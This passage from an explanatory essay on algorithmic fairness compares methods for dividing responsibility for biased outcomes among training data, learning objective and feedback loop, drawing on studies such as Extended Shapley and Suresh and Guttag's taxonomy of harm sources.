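Interactions this large also occur in real models. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) predicted which low-income Americans had public health insurance. They varied nine design decisions, including the type of model, which racial groups to leave out of training, and how to split the records into training and test sets. They gave each of the 61,440 combinations a score that is 0 when the model's true and false positive rates are the same for every racial group and 1 at worst. The scores covered the whole range.

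The method of splitting the records explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and the cutoff for turning a prediction into a decision explained 8.1%. The interaction between the two explained another 31.3%, so a cutoff's effect on fairness depended on how the records were split. For example, the cutoff that selected the tenth of people who seemed least likely to have coverage gave the least fair models with one splitting method and the fairest models, on average, with the other three.

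These percentages describe variation among the options that the researchers included, so they aren't shares of blame. Simson and colleagues also varied only the evaluation of each finished model, for instance by testing it on one city or by lumping all minority groups together. For 94.5% of the models, this could change the fairness score by at least 0.9. This is a more basic difficulty, because people need to agree on how to measure a harm before they divide responsibility for it. A company could pick a measurement that hides the harm.

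Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a smaller version of the eight-system experiment on language models. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of instructions and on the other's, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

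Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions, so Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining matters most. But this does not separate data from objective, because OLMo and T5 differ in their pretraining task as well as their text. OLMo learned to predict the next word, while T5 learned to fill in missing passages. The researchers got a similar result with Llama 2 and Mistral, which both predict the next word, so the difference in task is probably not the whole explanation.

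### Extended Shapley

Yona and colleagues developed the most direct method for dividing responsibility between data and a learning algorithm. Their method, Extended Shapley, assigns a value to every training example and one to the algorithm, which it compares with a baseline algorithm. They list five requirements:

1. An example that never affects either algorithm's performance gets a value of zero, and so does an algorithm that always performs exactly like the baseline.
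2. If one adds two measures of performance together, the values add together too.
3. The values of the algorithm and all the examples sum to the algorithm's performance on the full dataset.
4. Two examples with identical effects get equal values.
5. If adding a certain example always has the same effect as switching to the new algorithm, the two get equal values.

They prove that only one rule meets all five conditions. Under that rule, the algorithm's value is its average advantage over the baseline across random subsets of the data. To estimate it, researchers choose a subset size at random, from no examples to all of them, then draw a random subset of that size, train both algorithms on it and record the difference in performance. They average this difference over many repetitions.

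Valuing an algorithm by its performance across subsets of the training data can give a different answer from an ordinary accuracy comparison. In one test, Yona and colleagues predicted ovarian cancer from the medical records of 1,000 people. Logistic regression was 71.9% accurate and a random forest 69.0%, but the random forest still received a positive value because it did better than logistic regression when there was less data. That may be useful for comparing algorithms, but it is awkward for assigning responsibility, because a deployed system has usually learned from all of its data and most of the subsets correspond to systems that nobody used.

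One test of Extended Shapley examined unfairness in classifying faces as male or female. The researchers trained a logistic regression model on 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people, and tested it on 800 photographs from a collection balanced by sex and skin color. The model was 94% accurate overall, but it was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. The baseline was a hypothetical classifier that was equally accurate for everyone. Extended Shapley assigned 22.1 points of the gap to the algorithm and the remaining 0.8 to the data.

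This is weak evidence against blaming the data, because every subset came from the same lopsided collection. People who blame the data recommend a balanced collection, and the test did not include one. The baseline has no gap whatever data it learns from, so the 22.1 points are the model's average gap across the random subsets. The data's share is the difference between that average and the gap with all 1,000 photographs. Even if a balanced collection would have eliminated the gap, the calculation would still have assigned 22.1 points to the algorithm.

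The values of individual photographs are more informative than the small total for the data, in which positive and negative values cancel out. Photographs of men tended to make the model less fair, while photographs of Black women had the highest values.

The word "algorithm" also covers much more here than the objective. A neural network first turned each photograph into 128 numbers for the logistic regression, and that network had been trained on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. If those pictures included few Black women, some of the 22.1 points attributed to the algorithm came from that earlier training data. The three-part example above extends Yona and colleagues' idea by separating the objective from the rest of the algorithm and adding the loop. It also compares the deployed data with better data, rather than with smaller samples of the same data.

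### Choosing what to compare with

Each of these methods compares the real system with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can decide the result. Suppose the platform in the example argues that the right reference for its objective is the one its competitors use, which is identical to its own. The objective's share then falls from 13.7 points to zero. The comparison now starts at 6 points, the gap the objective produces alone, instead of 0, and those 6 points are no longer assigned to the data, the objective or the loop. The data's share rises to 15 points, the average of 10 and 20, and the loop's rises to 9 points, the average of 4 and 14.

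An engineer might reasonably compare the system with one the company could build next month, and a regulator might reasonably compare it with the fairest one that still does its job. The people dividing the blame should state and defend their choice of reference system before they see the results, since a company has an obvious reason to prefer comparison with the industry standard.

The baseline in the gender test shows how hard this can be. Yona and colleagues suggest that it could be a classifier that always gives the same answer. One that always answered "male" would be right about every man and wrong about every woman, which is as unfair as possible by their measure. A coin flip would be fair by that measure, since it is right about half the time for everyone, but few people would accept it in place of a model that is 94% accurate. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that they treated equity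 as desirable regardless of accuracy. They expect that a measure combining the two would assign less of the blame to the algorithm if reducing the gap always made the model less accurate.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Testing every combination of three parts requires training eight systems, but ten parts require 1,024, and each system needs several runs to average out chance. Sampling can greatly reduce this work. Simson and colleagues got almost the same ranking of the most important decisions from a random 1% of their combinations, and Yona and colleagues used sampling to value algorithms on a dataset with 45,000 training examples. But both worked with models that take little compute to train, and few companies would train a large language model even eight times to divide responsibility for its behavior.

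Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, try to avoid retraining. Their method records the many small steps by which training changes a model, then estimates how the finished model would behave if the steps in one stage had never happened. The estimate takes into account optimization settings as well as data. They checked the estimates by retraining models with a stage left out. The estimates' correlation with the retraining results was 0.86 to 0.98 for a model that detects toxic comments, but only 0.55 to 0.84 for one that classifies celebrities' hair color.

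The method could help engineers find a bad stage. In the toxic-comment model, Zhang and colleagues identified the three stages that did most to make it associate toxicity with words for race, gender or religion. Skipping them weakened the association. However, the method is least reliable for early stages, whose effects pass through everything that follows. Nobody has shown that it works on the largest models. It also estimates the effect of removing several stages by adding their separate effects. In the eight-system example, adding them would imply that repairing all three parts removed 58 points from a 30-point gap.

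The loop is the hardest part to test. If the data, objective and loop each have two versions, testing every combination on a real social network would require eight copies of the same society, some of which had never used the deployed version. Researchers can start again from the beginning only in a simulation. A company can stop retraining its model today, but its users keep the habits they already have, such as following the accounts that X's algorithm showed them. Stopping a loop may therefore remove much less harm than the loop caused.

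### Finding the stage where harm starts

Engineers sometimes need to know what kind of problem caused a harm more than what percentage of it to assign to each source. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two imaginary cases that look alike. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A co-worker finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable than men. He also adds more examples of women, but his model doesn't improve, because the labels are ratings by people who undervalue women.

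They object to the phrase "biased data" because it treats data as a fixed object and ignores the process that produced it. Instead, they divide the development of a system into stages and name seven sources of harm:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data accurately reflect an unfair world | A language model associates "nurse" with women |
| Representation bias | The sample leaves out or underrepresents some people | About 45% of the images in a widely used collection came from the United States and 1% from China |
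| Measurement bias | A proxy works differently for different groups | Arrests stand in for crime, though police patrol some areas more |
| Aggregation bias | One model treats different groups as if they were the same | Software reads a local rapper's lyrics as aggression |
| Learning bias | The objective or another training choice widens gaps in performance | Compressing a model makes it worse on rare cases |
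| Evaluation bias | The test data don't match the people who will use the system | Dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of a standard set of test faces |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something it wasn't built for | Judges use a prediction of future crime to decide the length of a sentence |

In Suresh and Guttag's framework, historical, representation and measurement bias mostly concern the data, while learning bias includes the objective. They treat the deployment loop as a feature of the whole process, which they describe as a cycle, rather than as a separate category.

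The stage where a problem starts isn't always the best place to fix it. In Hooker's examples, more data can reduce learning bias. Engineers may also get a fairer model from accurate records of an unfair world by deliberately sampling them unevenly. For this reason, Suresh and Guttag decline to give a checklist that matches each problem to a remedy.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that labels for finished models are not enough and researchers need to study how behavior develops during training. They criticize a "fix it in post" mentality, named after the film industry's habit of leaving problems for the editors. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

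The data's share of responsibility is also harder to define because examples a model sees late in training tend to influence it more than earlier ones. One can ask how much an example would matter on average if engineers shuffled the data and trained again, or how much it mattered in the run that produced the deployed model. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse these questions. A company choosing its next dataset would want to know the average effect, while someone harmed by the deployed model would want to know the effect in the run that produced it.

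One proposed goal is for researchers to predict a model's behavior before training it, then to intervene during training, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the behavior they want. Fairness research is far from this. Suppose engineers want the percentage of women in an image generator's pictures of each profession to match the real percentage. Using the real percentage in the training images isn't enough, and no one knows what percentage would work.

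Some people reply that neural networks are too complicated for such theories, or that companies must reduce harm now with whatever works. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary. Meta's bid adjustments for housing ads, for example, reduced the skew even though no one knew how much of it came from the click records. But the adjustments leave the source of the skew in place, so Meta has to repeat them for every new ad. Even a better theory of training would explain little about the loop, which depends on how people react after training ends.

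### Cause, repair and responsibility

People who ask whether the data are to blame may want to know what caused the harm, what to fix, or who should answer for it, and these questions can have different answers. In the eight-system example, the objective has the largest share by Shapley's rule, and repairing it removes the most harm. The loop has the smallest share and does no harm alone. But if a new objective would cost the platform $3 million, better data $1 million, and stopping the loop $100,000, and the platform has to bring the gap below 20 points, the cheapest repair is to stop the loop, which reduces the gap to 16.

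The best repair also depends on the target gap. No single repair brings the gap below 5 points. Repairing the objective and the loop reduces it to 4 points for $3.1 million, and repairing the data and the objective eliminates it for $4 million. So an engineer needs the table of eight measurements and a list of prices much more than the Shapley shares. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe their own scores as a way to find stages worth inspecting rather than an automatic remedy.

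Moral and legal responsibility depend on who controlled a part, who could have foreseen the harm, and who had a duty to check, none of which appear in a table of gaps. A data supplier that hid that its records left out most women could deserve most of the blame even if the data caused only a small share of the harm. Responsibility also doesn't have to add up to 100%, and courts can hold two parties each liable for the whole harm.

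Often one company chooses the data, the objective and the loop, as Meta does for ad delivery. Dividing responsibility among the three then helps little in deciding who is responsible. It helps more when different parties control different parts, as when an advertiser asks for clicks and a platform supplies the predictions.

*Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) describes a medical case in which the three questions have different answers. A model predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well for most patients but recommended sending home people with asthma, who were at high risk. The hospital had always sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care.

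The problem came from both the records, which reflected good medical care, and the choice of what to predict. The easiest repair might have been a rule telling doctors to ignore the model's advice for anyone with asthma, which would have changed neither the data nor the objective. If a hospital had used the model without checking it and a patient had died, the people who approved its use would have been responsible, not the doctors whose good care had produced the misleading records.
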